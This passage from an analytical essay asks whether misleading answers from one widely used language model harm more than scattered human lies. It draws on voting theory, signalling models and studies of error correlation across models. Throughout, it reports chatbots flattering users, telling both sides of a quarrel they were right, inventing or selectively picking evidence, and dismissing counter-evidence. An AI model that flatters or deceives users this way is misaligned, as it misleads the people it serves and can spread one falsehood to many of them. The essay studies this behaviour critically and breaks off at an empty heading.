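Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, extended the theorem to voters whose judgements depend on each other. He showed that a majority can still do better than a typical individual if the average correlation between votes is low enough. This suggests that partly correlated sources can retain some value. It also gives a reason to protect free speech, since people who hear competing views are less likely to make the same mistakes.

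The pattern of correlation matters as well as its average. Suppose six of your eleven advisers use the same model and the other five are independent, with each still misleading you 20% of the time. The six always give the same answer and form a majority, so the majority misleads you whenever the model does, which is 20% of the time. The rate would be the same if all eleven used the model, even though the average correlation between advisers here is only about 0.27.

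Now suppose that 27% of the time all eleven advisers copy one source, and otherwise they decide independently. The average correlation is the same, but a majority misleads you only about 6% of the time. The effective number of sources is about three in both cases, which is right for an average of estimates but doesn't predict how a vote will turn out. For a committee or an electorate, whether the users of one model make up a majority may matter more than how correlated people are overall.

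### Harm that grows faster than the numbers

If each extra misled person adds the same amount of harm, correlation doesn't change the expected harm. The case that correlation makes deception worse is therefore much stronger where harm grows faster than the number of people misled. Suppose harm is proportional to the square of that number, so that misleading twice as many people does four times the harm. Expected harm is then proportional to the square of the average number of people misled, plus the variance of that number. In the example of a million statements, this sum is about one million if the statements are independent and one billion if either all or none mislead. The expected number of misled people is the same in both cases, but the expected harm is about a thousand times greater in the second.

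The square is only an illustration, but harm may well accelerate in this way, because people who aren't misled protect those who are. They can outvote them, trade against them or tell them they are wrong. As more people believe the same falsehood, fewer are left to do this.

A vote is the simplest example, because a small number of mistaken voters often doesn't change the result. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and the better option would win by 520,000 to 480,000. If a thousand scattered voters are misled into choosing the other option, the better option still wins easily. In the all-or-none case, there is a one in a thousand chance that everyone is misled and the better option loses.

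But if the better option leads by only a hundred votes, correlation makes a wrong result less likely. About half of a thousand scattered misled voters would have chosen the better option, so losing them will almost certainly reverse the result. In the all-or-none case, the chance of a reversal is still one in a thousand. Correlation is therefore most dangerous when society has a comfortable margin of safety, because only a shared error can exhaust it.

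Markets also rely on people making different mistakes. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a joint forecast. Someone who overrates the chance of the event buys, someone who underrates it sells, and their errors offset each other in the price. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a market whose traders were ten copies of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each copy received a hundred simulated dollars to trade on questions with one true and one false answer, taken from a test of common misconceptions. Each question had three rounds of trading, and each copy saw the current price before deciding whether to buy.

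The market chose the right answer about 68% of the time, and a single copy alone did so about 70% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but the market showed no sign of the improvement a crowd is supposed to bring. Increasing the number of copies from five to forty didn't help either. The copies were all right or all wrong on many more questions than independent traders would have been, and Begin and colleagues estimate that ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

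The experiment used a small model, tested mistakes rather than deception, and left out human traders who might know better. In a real market, someone who notices that the copies are wrong can profit by betting against them, which moves the price back. But the experiment's pricing rule makes it increasingly expensive to overturn a confident consensus. Begin and colleagues present this as a protection against manipulators, but it would also discourage a well-informed trader with little money.

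When a falsehood becomes the professional consensus, it can also mislead the people who would normally correct it. If doctors make scattered mistakes about doses, a colleague or pharmacist will catch many of them. Suppose instead that the doctor, the colleague and the pharmacist all consult the same model, which gives the wrong dose for one drug. The patient gets three matching answers and feels safer, although all three came from the same model.

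Trust may increase the harm further. Evans and colleagues point out that people who trust AI systems will make more high-stakes decisions without checking what they are told, so an occasional falsehood could do more damage. They raise this as a possible drawback of making AI systems more truthful, but reply that total harm would probably still fall, because frequent small harms could outweigh rare large ones. The reply is good and also applies to correlation. A model that seldom misleads may do less total damage than many unreliable advisers, even if its failures are shared. The correlation argument is strongest when the model and the advisers mislead equally often, or when a single large failure would be very hard to undo.

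### Whether voters' errors cancel out

Political scientists and economists have already debated whether errors average out among human voters. In *The Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1992) studied decades of American opinion polls. They accepted that many individuals know little about policy and give unstable answers, but argued that public opinion as a whole is mostly stable and responds sensibly to events. Random errors in individual answers largely cancel when we add the answers together.

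Suppose that 10,000 voters out of a million know which of two options is better and the other 990,000 toss a coin. The better option will get about 505,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 500, so it is practically certain to win. One informed voter in a hundred is enough because everyone else's errors offset each other.

Caplan (2007), in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, argued that voters' errors don't cancel because many of them run in the same direction. He found that the American public was consistently more pessimistic about the economy than economists were, and more suspicious of markets and foreign trade. In terms of the formula, Page and Shapiro mainly describe how σ²/n shrinks in a large population, while Caplan claims that b is not zero.

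A very small bias can change the result. If 51% of the uninformed voters favour the worse option instead of 50%, the better one gets about 495,000 votes and loses. That shift involves only 9,900 people, about as many as know the right answer. To have this effect, a widely used model would only have to move a small share of voters in the same direction, which scattered liars with different aims would find hard to do.

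Caplan's evidence depends on treating economists as the standard of truth. He adjusted for differences such as income and ideology, but a critic can still say that economists share a bias of their own. The stable public opinion in Page and Shapiro's evidence suggests that random errors cancel, but a population with a constant bias would also have stable opinions. Public opinion that responds sensibly to events is better evidence, although researchers have to judge which responses are sensible. I don't think either book settles how large voters' shared bias is, but the dispute shows that human errors can be correlated too. If Caplan is right, society already had to deal with shared errors before language models existed.

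### What the argument assumes

We can calculate what follows from a given correlation, but the calculation doesn't establish that any model has one. We also need four further assumptions before we can conclude much about real AI deception from this argument.

The misleading answers must have much the same content. If a model falsely tells users with different questions that it ran a search, its answers are highly correlated on whether it searched but may be only weakly correlated on what the users asked.

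If the harm works through an average or a vote, the answers must also push people in the same direction. The sycophantic model that agrees with both sides about a tax might leave a referendum's result unchanged, though it could make both sides more certain. Correlation can undermine dispersal and cross-checking without a common direction, because a thousand people can share a false treaty date that favours no side.

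A misleading statement creates a false belief only if the listener believes it. Suppose that all million statements mislead or none does, as before, but each listener independently believes a misleading statement only 10% of the time. This scepticism reduces the expected number of people with a false belief from 1,000 to 100, and the correlation between listeners from 1 to about 0.1. But in the one case in a thousand where the model fails, a hundred thousand people still end up with the same false belief, and with a correlation of 0.1, errors in a crowd of any size average out no better than they would among ten independent people.

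Finally, correction must be slow. A fault that misleads 10,000 new people a day will have misled 10,000 if the developer fixes it after a day, and about 600,000 if it lasts two months. The formulas treat the number of misleading statements as fixed, so they leave out the possibility that someone catches a uniform falsehood sooner.

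## The case that correlation adds little harm

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false beliefs, even in the calculations that make it look dangerous. The argument that correlation adds little harm can start from this result.

### Harms that simply add up

Suppose n people each ask a question, each answer has probability p of misleading, and each misleading answer does harm h. Then:

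expected total harm = n × p × h

If ten million people ask a question today, one answer in a thousand misleads, and a misleading answer costs the person who gets it £2, the expected cost is £20,000. The correlation ρ doesn't affect this figure, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its parts depend on each other. The expected cost is therefore the same whether everyone asks one model or ten million unconnected advisers. This also holds when the harms are unequal, since we can multiply each person's probability of being misled by her harm and add up the results.

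Many everyday deceptions seem to fit this description. If a model tells a man that his limerick is witty, any harm to him doesn't depend on whether it has told other people the same about theirs.

In some cases correlation may reduce harm. A claimant who is told the wrong deadline for a benefit and applies late will probably lose the money. If a hundred thousand claimants apply late because they were all told the same wrong date, the office may well extend the deadline. Harm then grows more slowly than the number of people misled. Suppose it grows with the square root of that number. If a thousand scattered people out of a million are misled, the harm is about 32 units. If instead there is a one in a thousand chance that all million are misled, the expected harm is only 1 unit (a thousandth of the square root of a million).

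This argument is reconstructed from elementary probability and isn't any particular author's position. It doesn't imply that the total harm is small. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The paper cites a count of almost 300 documented cases of delusional spiraling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously confident of an outlandish belief. One man came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and another that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. These beliefs have little in common, and each could ruin a life without anybody else sharing it. If such harms are separate, a high total comes from the rate and the number of users, not from correlation.

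The argument fails when the harm to one person depends on what happens to another. Suppose Maya and Tom fall out, and each asks for advice. The friendship recovers if either apologises, but ends if both are told they were right. Each adviser has a 20% chance of being a flatterer, so both friends are flattered 4% of the time if they ask separate advisers and 20% of the time if they ask the same model. On average, 0.4 people are flattered in either case, but the friendship is five times as likely to end when they share a model. The friends don't need to believe the same falsehood for this to happen, since each believes that they were the one in the right.

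Some evidence suggests that flattery affects quarrels in this way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that had been instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other version was critical rather than neutral. The study also questioned only one side of each quarrel.

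Cheng and colleagues suggest another way harms can interact. Participants rated the approving model's responses more highly and were more willing to use it again. If developers train models on users' approval, one user's liking for flattery can make the model flatter everyone else more. Separate flatterers would not learn from each other's audiences in this way.

### A bias that listeners can subtract

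Harms can interact only if people are misled, and a listener who knows a speaker's bias may not be misled. Suppose a reviewer marks essays out of ten and always adds one point. A reader who knows this can subtract the point to get the grade the essay deserved. But if another reviewer gives every essay a ten, the reader can't work out the deserved grade from the mark.

| Deserved grade | Reviewer who adds one point | Reviewer who calls everything good |
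|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Knowing about the second reviewer's bias is much less useful. If every deserved grade from one to ten is equally common, the average is 5.5, so his tens are 4.5 points too high on average. A reader can subtract 4.5, but then she estimates every essay at 5.5, which she could have done without the reviewer. Her estimates are no longer too high on average, but she can't use them to tell which essays are better, and they are typically off by about 2.9 points.

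A listener can undo a bias completely only if different truths lead to different messages. The first reviewer's grades meet this condition up to a deserved grade of eight. Above that he runs out of scale, so a deserved nine and a deserved ten receive the same grade.

Under this condition, sameness makes discounting easier, because a single person who measures one model's inflation can tell everyone else how much to subtract.

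Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it. By these definitions, if all of a model's users subtracted the point, its inflated grades could still be lies but would not count as AI deception.

### Inflated language and credulous listeners

Economists have worked out when this kind of discounting can last even though the speaker wants to be believed. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) considers a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't, such as a student's ability. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate that ability, but misrepresenting the truth places a burden on the sender, and each further exaggeration adds more to it than the last. The burden could be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

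In the equilibria that Kartik studies, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender almost always exaggerates and the receiver allows for it. A professor who wrote a strictly accurate reference, for example, would harm her student, because readers would subtract the usual exaggeration and think him worse than he is. So everyone still bears the burden of lying, although it doesn't systematically deceive anyone.

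Some information is still lost when the scale has a maximum, because the best students all receive the same message, as the nine and the ten do in the table. Kartik finds that this happens however large the penalty for lying is. When the penalty is very large, messages are nearly truthful and few students share the top one, but when it is close to zero, messages are extremely inflated and large groups of students receive the same one. The reviewer who adds one point and the one who calls everything good are roughly the two ends of this range.

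Training penalizes false statements, which is perhaps the closest thing a language model has to the sender's penalty for lying. If this penalty is weak compared with the reward for pleasing users, the analogy suggests that praise will bunch at the top of the scale, where nobody can correct for it. But the analogy may not hold, because the sender here chooses its words strategically and a language model may not.

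The receivers in that model are all sophisticated. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, let some listeners believe whatever they hear, and remove the maximum from the scale. In one of their examples, a financial analyst knows that a share is worth x, wants investors to value it on average at x + b, and can lie at no cost. A fraction α of the investors are credulous, and the rest work out the true value from what he says. If he announces m, the average valuation is (1 − α)x + αm. Setting this equal to x + b gives his best announcement:

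m = x + b/α

Suppose the share is worth £100 and the analyst wants an average valuation of £105. If a quarter of investors are credulous, he announces £120. They value the share at £120, everyone else values it at £100, and the average is £105. If only one investor in a hundred is credulous, he has to announce £600.

This result counts against the hope that discounting will solve the problem. For every hundred investors, the total overvaluation is £500 in both cases, but 25 people share it in the first and one person bears all of it in the second. As more people learn to discount, the analyst exaggerates more, and the remaining believers are worse off. Nobody should take the £600 literally, because it depends on investors who will believe any number and an analyst who can announce any number. Even so, the average listener can be well protected while a few are badly deceived.

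Kartik and colleagues wrote about analysts, advertisers and academic advisers who inflate grades, so extending their result to language models is again a reconstruction. They use the result to argue *for* intervention. They argue that forcing financial firms to separate research from investment banking would protect credulous investors, while sophisticated ones would lose nothing.

### Why the bias is hard to see in a private conversation

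To correct for a bias, people have to know that it exists, its direction and roughly how large it is. Pupils find out that a reviewer is generous by comparing marks. But a woman who shows her essay to a model sees only her own mark, and she may have no reason to think the model would have praised a worse essay just as warmly.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Each person had talked to only one version, as users normally do. Contrary evidence from outside may not help much either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. These logs come from people who had already got into trouble, so they aren't a guide to ordinary use, but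 they show how a chatbot can explain away evidence that might have exposed its bias.

If ignorance is the problem, telling people about the bias should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the chat that gave no information, and a second group read there that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read in addition that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

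The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective it seemed, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably change what people thought about their own conflict. Their belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and their willingness to make amends hardly changed. People had learned that the chatbot was biased, but they don't seem to have corrected for the bias when weighing its advice.

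However, the experiment doesn't show that warnings are useless. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, and their results don't rule out that warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by more than that, since the margins of error extend to about 0.2 in the helpful direction. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much people without a warning were already discounting the flattery. The label gave the direction of the chatbot's bias but not its size, so it was more like "this reviewer can be generous" than "subtract one point".

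Perhaps people are just bad at discounting, and more careful reasoners would manage it. Chandra and colleagues tested this with simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Each user starts undecided between a true and a false claim, for instance about whether a vaccine is safe, and talks to a chatbot for a hundred rounds. In every round, the user states a view and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. The chatbot then either reports one at random or, when it is being sycophantic, says whatever best supports the user's stated view, inventing evidence if necessary.

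Users who knew nothing about sycophancy often became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, and half of them did when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along, became this sure much less often. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, it still happened to them more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easier to detect and it happened less often again.

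Discounting partly works here. A user who recognises that a chatbot is thoroughly sycophantic ignores it and stays undecided, so she avoids a false belief but doesn't gain a true one. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous because it is informative often enough to be worth listening to. However, the simulated users have nobody else to ask, so the results probably exaggerate the risk to someone who also talks to friends.

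Truthfulness doesn't solve the problem either. When Chandra and colleagues prevented the chatbot from inventing evidence, it could still choose which true evidence to mention. Among users who knew about sycophancy, this selective evidence caused delusion more often than invented evidence did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy as a bias in which evidence people see, and finds that it can leave a rational user strongly committed to a belief on very little evidence. Someone who knows that a chatbot withholds unwelcome facts can trust it less, but she can't work out what those facts are.

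### Textbooks, official lies and public pretence

People have always lived with correlated falsehoods as well as scattered ones, so a thousand scattered flatterers may be the wrong comparison. Politeness makes whole populations lean towards saying pleasant things, as the diary studies found, and people also share false beliefs about particular facts. From the 1920s until the mid-1950s, biology textbooks taught that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the usual number is 46. The error made no difference to most of the students who learned it.

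Governments also tell everyone the same lie. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, the US government announced that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Newspapers carried this story to millions of readers.

A population can even mislead itself without anyone coordinating the lies. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. If most people in a town privately dislike the mayor but praise him in public, each of them hears only praise and may wrongly conclude that he is popular.

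Kuran used the idea to explain why regimes that look secure can collapse suddenly, as those in Eastern Europe did in 1989. Suppose a town has ten residents who dislike the mayor, and each will say so once enough others have. One will speak first, two need two others to have spoken, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first resident speaks, nobody joins in, and the others could keep up the pretence for years. But if one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, he speaks too. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the next resident to join them, and so on until all ten have spoken.

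On this view, a widely used model should be compared to a broadcaster or a textbook publisher, not a friend. We already know that society can survive misleading broadcasters and mistaken textbooks. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the argument. It rejects the common picture of a model as an intelligent agent and compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. But it doesn't claim that shared falsehoods do little harm, so that conclusion is a reconstruction too.

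The history Farrell and colleagues describe suggests a more cautious conclusion. They say that people had good reason to fear that print and television would spread misinformation. Editors, peer review and libel law moderated the effects of print with varying success, but only because people made a sustained effort to create them. If society copes with mistaken textbooks because of such institutions, that is little comfort when people are still developing the institutions for a new technology.

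These institutions also rely on publication. Everyone who opens a textbook sees the same page, so a teacher can point out a mistake and the publisher can correct it in the next edition. The Americans told the whole world their story about the weather aircraft, and it collapsed within days, when Khrushchev revealed that the Soviet Union had the wreckage and the pilot, alive. If officials had told the story only to people who asked, one at a time and in slightly different words, he would have had no announcement to contradict. A model answers people in roughly this way. Anyone can ask it the same question, so the answers aren't secret, but an expert has no particular reason to ask what a stranger asked yesterday.

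Publishing a false claim doesn't always get it corrected, though. The wrong chromosome count was in print for three decades, in front of the people best able to fix it. Preference falsification takes place entirely in public and lasts because people fear the consequences of contradicting it. Privacy might help there, since a resident could ask a model about the mayor without her neighbours hearing. But she may not get a better answer, because a model trained mainly on what people have written publicly could have learned the same pretence.

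### When correlation would add little

The three arguments don't all have to succeed. Correlation adds nothing to the expected harm if each false belief harms only the person who holds it and nobody else's knowledge would have protected them. Both conditions plausibly hold for false praise of a limerick, even if its writer believes every word, but they are much less plausible for advice about a quarrel, a vote or a dose of medicine.

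Even where harms interact, correlation would matter little if users could correct for the bias. To do so, they must know its size and direction and allow for it when they act, and the model's answers must still vary with the truth. A model that raised every essay's grade by one point might meet these conditions once somebody published the figure, at least for essays below the top of the scale, but a model that adjusts its praise to each writer's hopes would not. The few users who never hear about the bias would also need protection.

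If people pass on their false beliefs and don't discount what they hear, the comparison with textbooks matters most. It would hold if somebody regularly collected a model's answers and showed them to critics who did not depend on the same model, and if corrections reached users before they acted on the falsehood. A wrong treaty date would probably do little damage under those conditions. A wrong dose could harm people before a correction arrived, even if corrections came as quickly as they usually do for textbooks.

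## How alike one model's misleading answers are across users

Two people who ask a model the same question can get different answers, unlike two readers of the same textbook. A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are the same for every user, but the text usually differs because people phrase their requests differently, and a company's app may add its own instructions or details from the user's earlier chats.

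Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a treaty nine times out of ten. If a thousand people ask, about 900 of them get the wrong date. If it gives the wrong date only one time in ten, about a hundred people get it, and anyone who asks again will probably get the right one. In both cases the model samples each answer independently, but the number of people who get the wrong date depends on a probability that the model's weights make the same for everyone.

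### Copies of the same model

Begin and colleagues, whose simulated markets did no better than a single copy of the model, also measured how correlated the copies' errors were. They had four small models from different families answer the same questions several times. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.40 for two models from different families. In markets of only Llama copies trying to find the truth, the correlation stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 whether five or forty copies took part, which explains why adding copies didn't help.

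Real users vary more than these copies did. Begin and colleagues tested how much variety helps by changing the temperature, which controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. In another test, they gave the ten copies different roles, such as a sceptic or an expert in the field.

| Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Error correlation | Independent forecasters they are worth |
|---|---|---|
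| Temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.43 |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 |

The highest temperature scattered the errors most, but it also lowered accuracy from about 70% to 62%. The roles roughly represent users who approach the same question differently. They lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, so variety among users probably scatters some errors.

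Part of the similarity comes from preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and make it more likely to give the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. They think the training pushes every copy towards the same most-preferred answer. The correlation rose more in another pair of models, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the first model in that pair answered barely better than chance, and errors from guessing don't correlate much.

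These figures may overstate the correlation in ordinary use. They come from a workshop paper about mostly small models, which may all have learned the misconceptions in the test from similar texts. Each question also had only one wrong answer, so two copies that were both wrong had to give the same answer.

Even when a model can be wrong in many ways, it often repeats the same mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a visual path-following task whose answer was a sequence of eight colours. Each model went through the pictures three times. When two runs of one model both failed on a picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

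Numerical estimates let researchers directly test whether errors cancel, because estimates can be too high or too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions such as "how many bricks are there in London?". They measured errors in powers of ten, so answering ten million when the truth is one million counts as an error of 1. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from answer to answer.

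The remainders behaved like chance, with a correlation close to zero between copies. But the model's average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. With unbiased answers to each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%. As in the treaty example, each draw is independent, but the model keeps going wrong on the same questions.

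Discounting would not have helped much either. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct each model's estimates. This removed the overall bias (b in the earlier formula) but not the errors on particular questions (the ρσ² term).

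Three rounds of discussion between copies of the model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Someone who watched them converge might well become more confident in an estimate that had not improved.

In all these tests the copies answered essentially the same question, while real users would word it differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that disappear when the question is rephrased from those that recur whatever the wording. The recurring ones can reach nearly everyone who asks, rather than only the people who use certain wordings.

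An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish errors a model makes consistently from errors that vary. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives the example of two versions of Llama 3 that made the same error on a medical test. They look equally bad on the test, but only the version tuned to follow instructions gave the wrong answer consistently. That version is more worrying here because its error would spread a single piece of misinformation.

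### Asking a different model

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

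Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. Having the same developer added about two percentage points to the agreement rate, while the rate was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models make fewer errors, but asking another good model may therefore be a less reliable way to catch those that remain. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to almost every question they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

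Random picking may be too low a standard, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong options are tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed answers from both leaderboards using a formula from educational testing:

probability that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the formula can treat a tempting wrong option as a difficult one. Jo and colleagues subtracted the predicted probability from what each model did, then measured how these differences correlated between models. When they assumed that all items were equally easy, the models looked strongly related. Once they let difficulty vary, much of the correlation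 disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But this doesn't prove that the models err independently. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed almost unrelated, because a question that all the models missed looked like a hard question. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families more closely than their accuracy or subject strengths. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the excess agreement there is real. They also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

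Whether the choice of baseline matters depends on what we want to know. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and any model gets 10% of them wrong, while the other half are hard, and any model gets 50% of them wrong. Two models whose errors are independent on each question will each be wrong 30% of the time overall. But when the first is wrong, the question was probably a hard one, so the second is wrong about 43% of the time. Under the formula, difficulty explains the whole rise from 30% to 43%, so there is no excess agreement. But someone who gets a wrong answer from the first model and asks the second still has about a 43% chance of getting another wrong answer.

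The baseline does matter when we compare models with people, who also make more errors on hard questions. If plumbers and models fail on the same boilers, switching from plumbers to models won't make people's errors any more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but that figure comes from earlier research on different questions.

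Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for part of the baseline problem by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. They looked for signs that could predict which of 38 models would fail together. One sign was how well two models' writing compressed together, since a compression program can store two texts with similar patterns in little more space than one.

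Pairs of models whose writing had less in common in this sense tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests. The association was modest, with a partial rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. Similarity in meaning barely predicted shared wrong answers when Tieman and Markou controlled only for accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Choosing a dissimilar model therefore seems to help, but the user would have to know which models are dissimilar, and a different company name is weak evidence of that.

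People also ask for stories, excuses and explanations, where a model can make up far more varied answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models answered each open-ended request fifty times. The fifty most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all fifty would have come from a single model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will naturally look alike next to an answer about something else. They still found some excess similarity and leave open whether the "hivemind" is real, but they also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Two people whom a model misleads about a web search will probably hear different details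 of what it supposedly found.

### The same flattery with different contents

A model can be very consistently sycophantic while giving opposite answers. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that each writer was not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side, then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version.

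On average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. In one case, a mother had called her daughter "young and stupid" during an argument about birth control, and the daughter later refused to help her. GPT-4o told each of them that she was not in the wrong. Google's Gemini sided with the daughter both times.

The 48% may somewhat overstate how often models flatter. The models could only choose between two verdicts, so a model that found neither side much at fault had to clear both. The rewritten stories may also have made the wrongdoers look better than they were. A person who read only the mother's version might clear her too, without wanting to please her.

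The habit is stable, though. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of these paired stories to the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, repeating each pair in three fresh conversations. In 91% of the combinations of app and conflict, the app either cleared both sides all three times or never did. If each result were a coin toss, all three would match only a quarter of the time.

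However, users of the same model don't all encounter this habit equally often. When Klem and Peters used DeepSeek's model through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, it cleared both sides in 82% of the conflicts, but in only 43% when they used the company's app. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. The study can't show which feature of the apps caused these differences. It does suggest that a model's users shouldn't be treated as one uniform group, and that tests through the API, which most researchers use, may not show what the public gets.

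Cheng and colleagues found that the preference datasets used in preference optimisation reward sycophancy, and in the experiments with Tulu 3, this kind of training made errors more alike. A single round of training may do both, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Because the content of flattery follows the user, it can cancel in a way that a wrong treaty date can't. Suppose a model moves each user's opinion of a tax by an amount d towards the side they already favour, and a share s of the users support the tax. The average opinion then moves by:

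d × s − d × (1 − s) = d(2s − 1)

If the users are evenly divided, the average doesn't move. If 60% support the tax, the average moves by 0.2d in favour. Opposite falsehoods cancel only to the extent that users disagree, and where most users share a mistake, the model pushes the average further towards it.

Errors in users' beliefs about themselves don't cancel out, even when the users are evenly divided. The mother and daughter hear opposite things about who was to blame, but each hears that she behaved well. If we asked everyone who had consulted a sycophantic model to rate their own behavior in their last quarrel, the average rating would be too high.

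Flattery about private matters also stays dispersed. A thousand people told they were right in a thousand different quarrels share no false belief beyond a general sense of being in the right. Flattery about public matters is less dispersed because users already share beliefs about them. If a thousand people suspect that a vaccine is dangerous and a model confirms this to each of them, they all hear the same falsehood. They already held the belief, but the model failed to correct any of them.

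The usefulness of cross-checking depends on the second source. Asking the same model again in other words may expose a falsehood that depends on the wording, but if the falsehood survives every wording, the user needs a different source, such as a reference book. With flattery, a user who retells her side will usually get the same verdict. The mother and daughter could expose the model without an expert by comparing what it told them, although people in the middle of a quarrel may be unlikely to do this. A user could also describe the conflict from the other person's point of view and see whether the verdict changes. Cheng and colleagues tested several ways to reduce sycophancy, including a similar method of rewriting requests in the third person, with mixed results.

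### How to measure correlated deception

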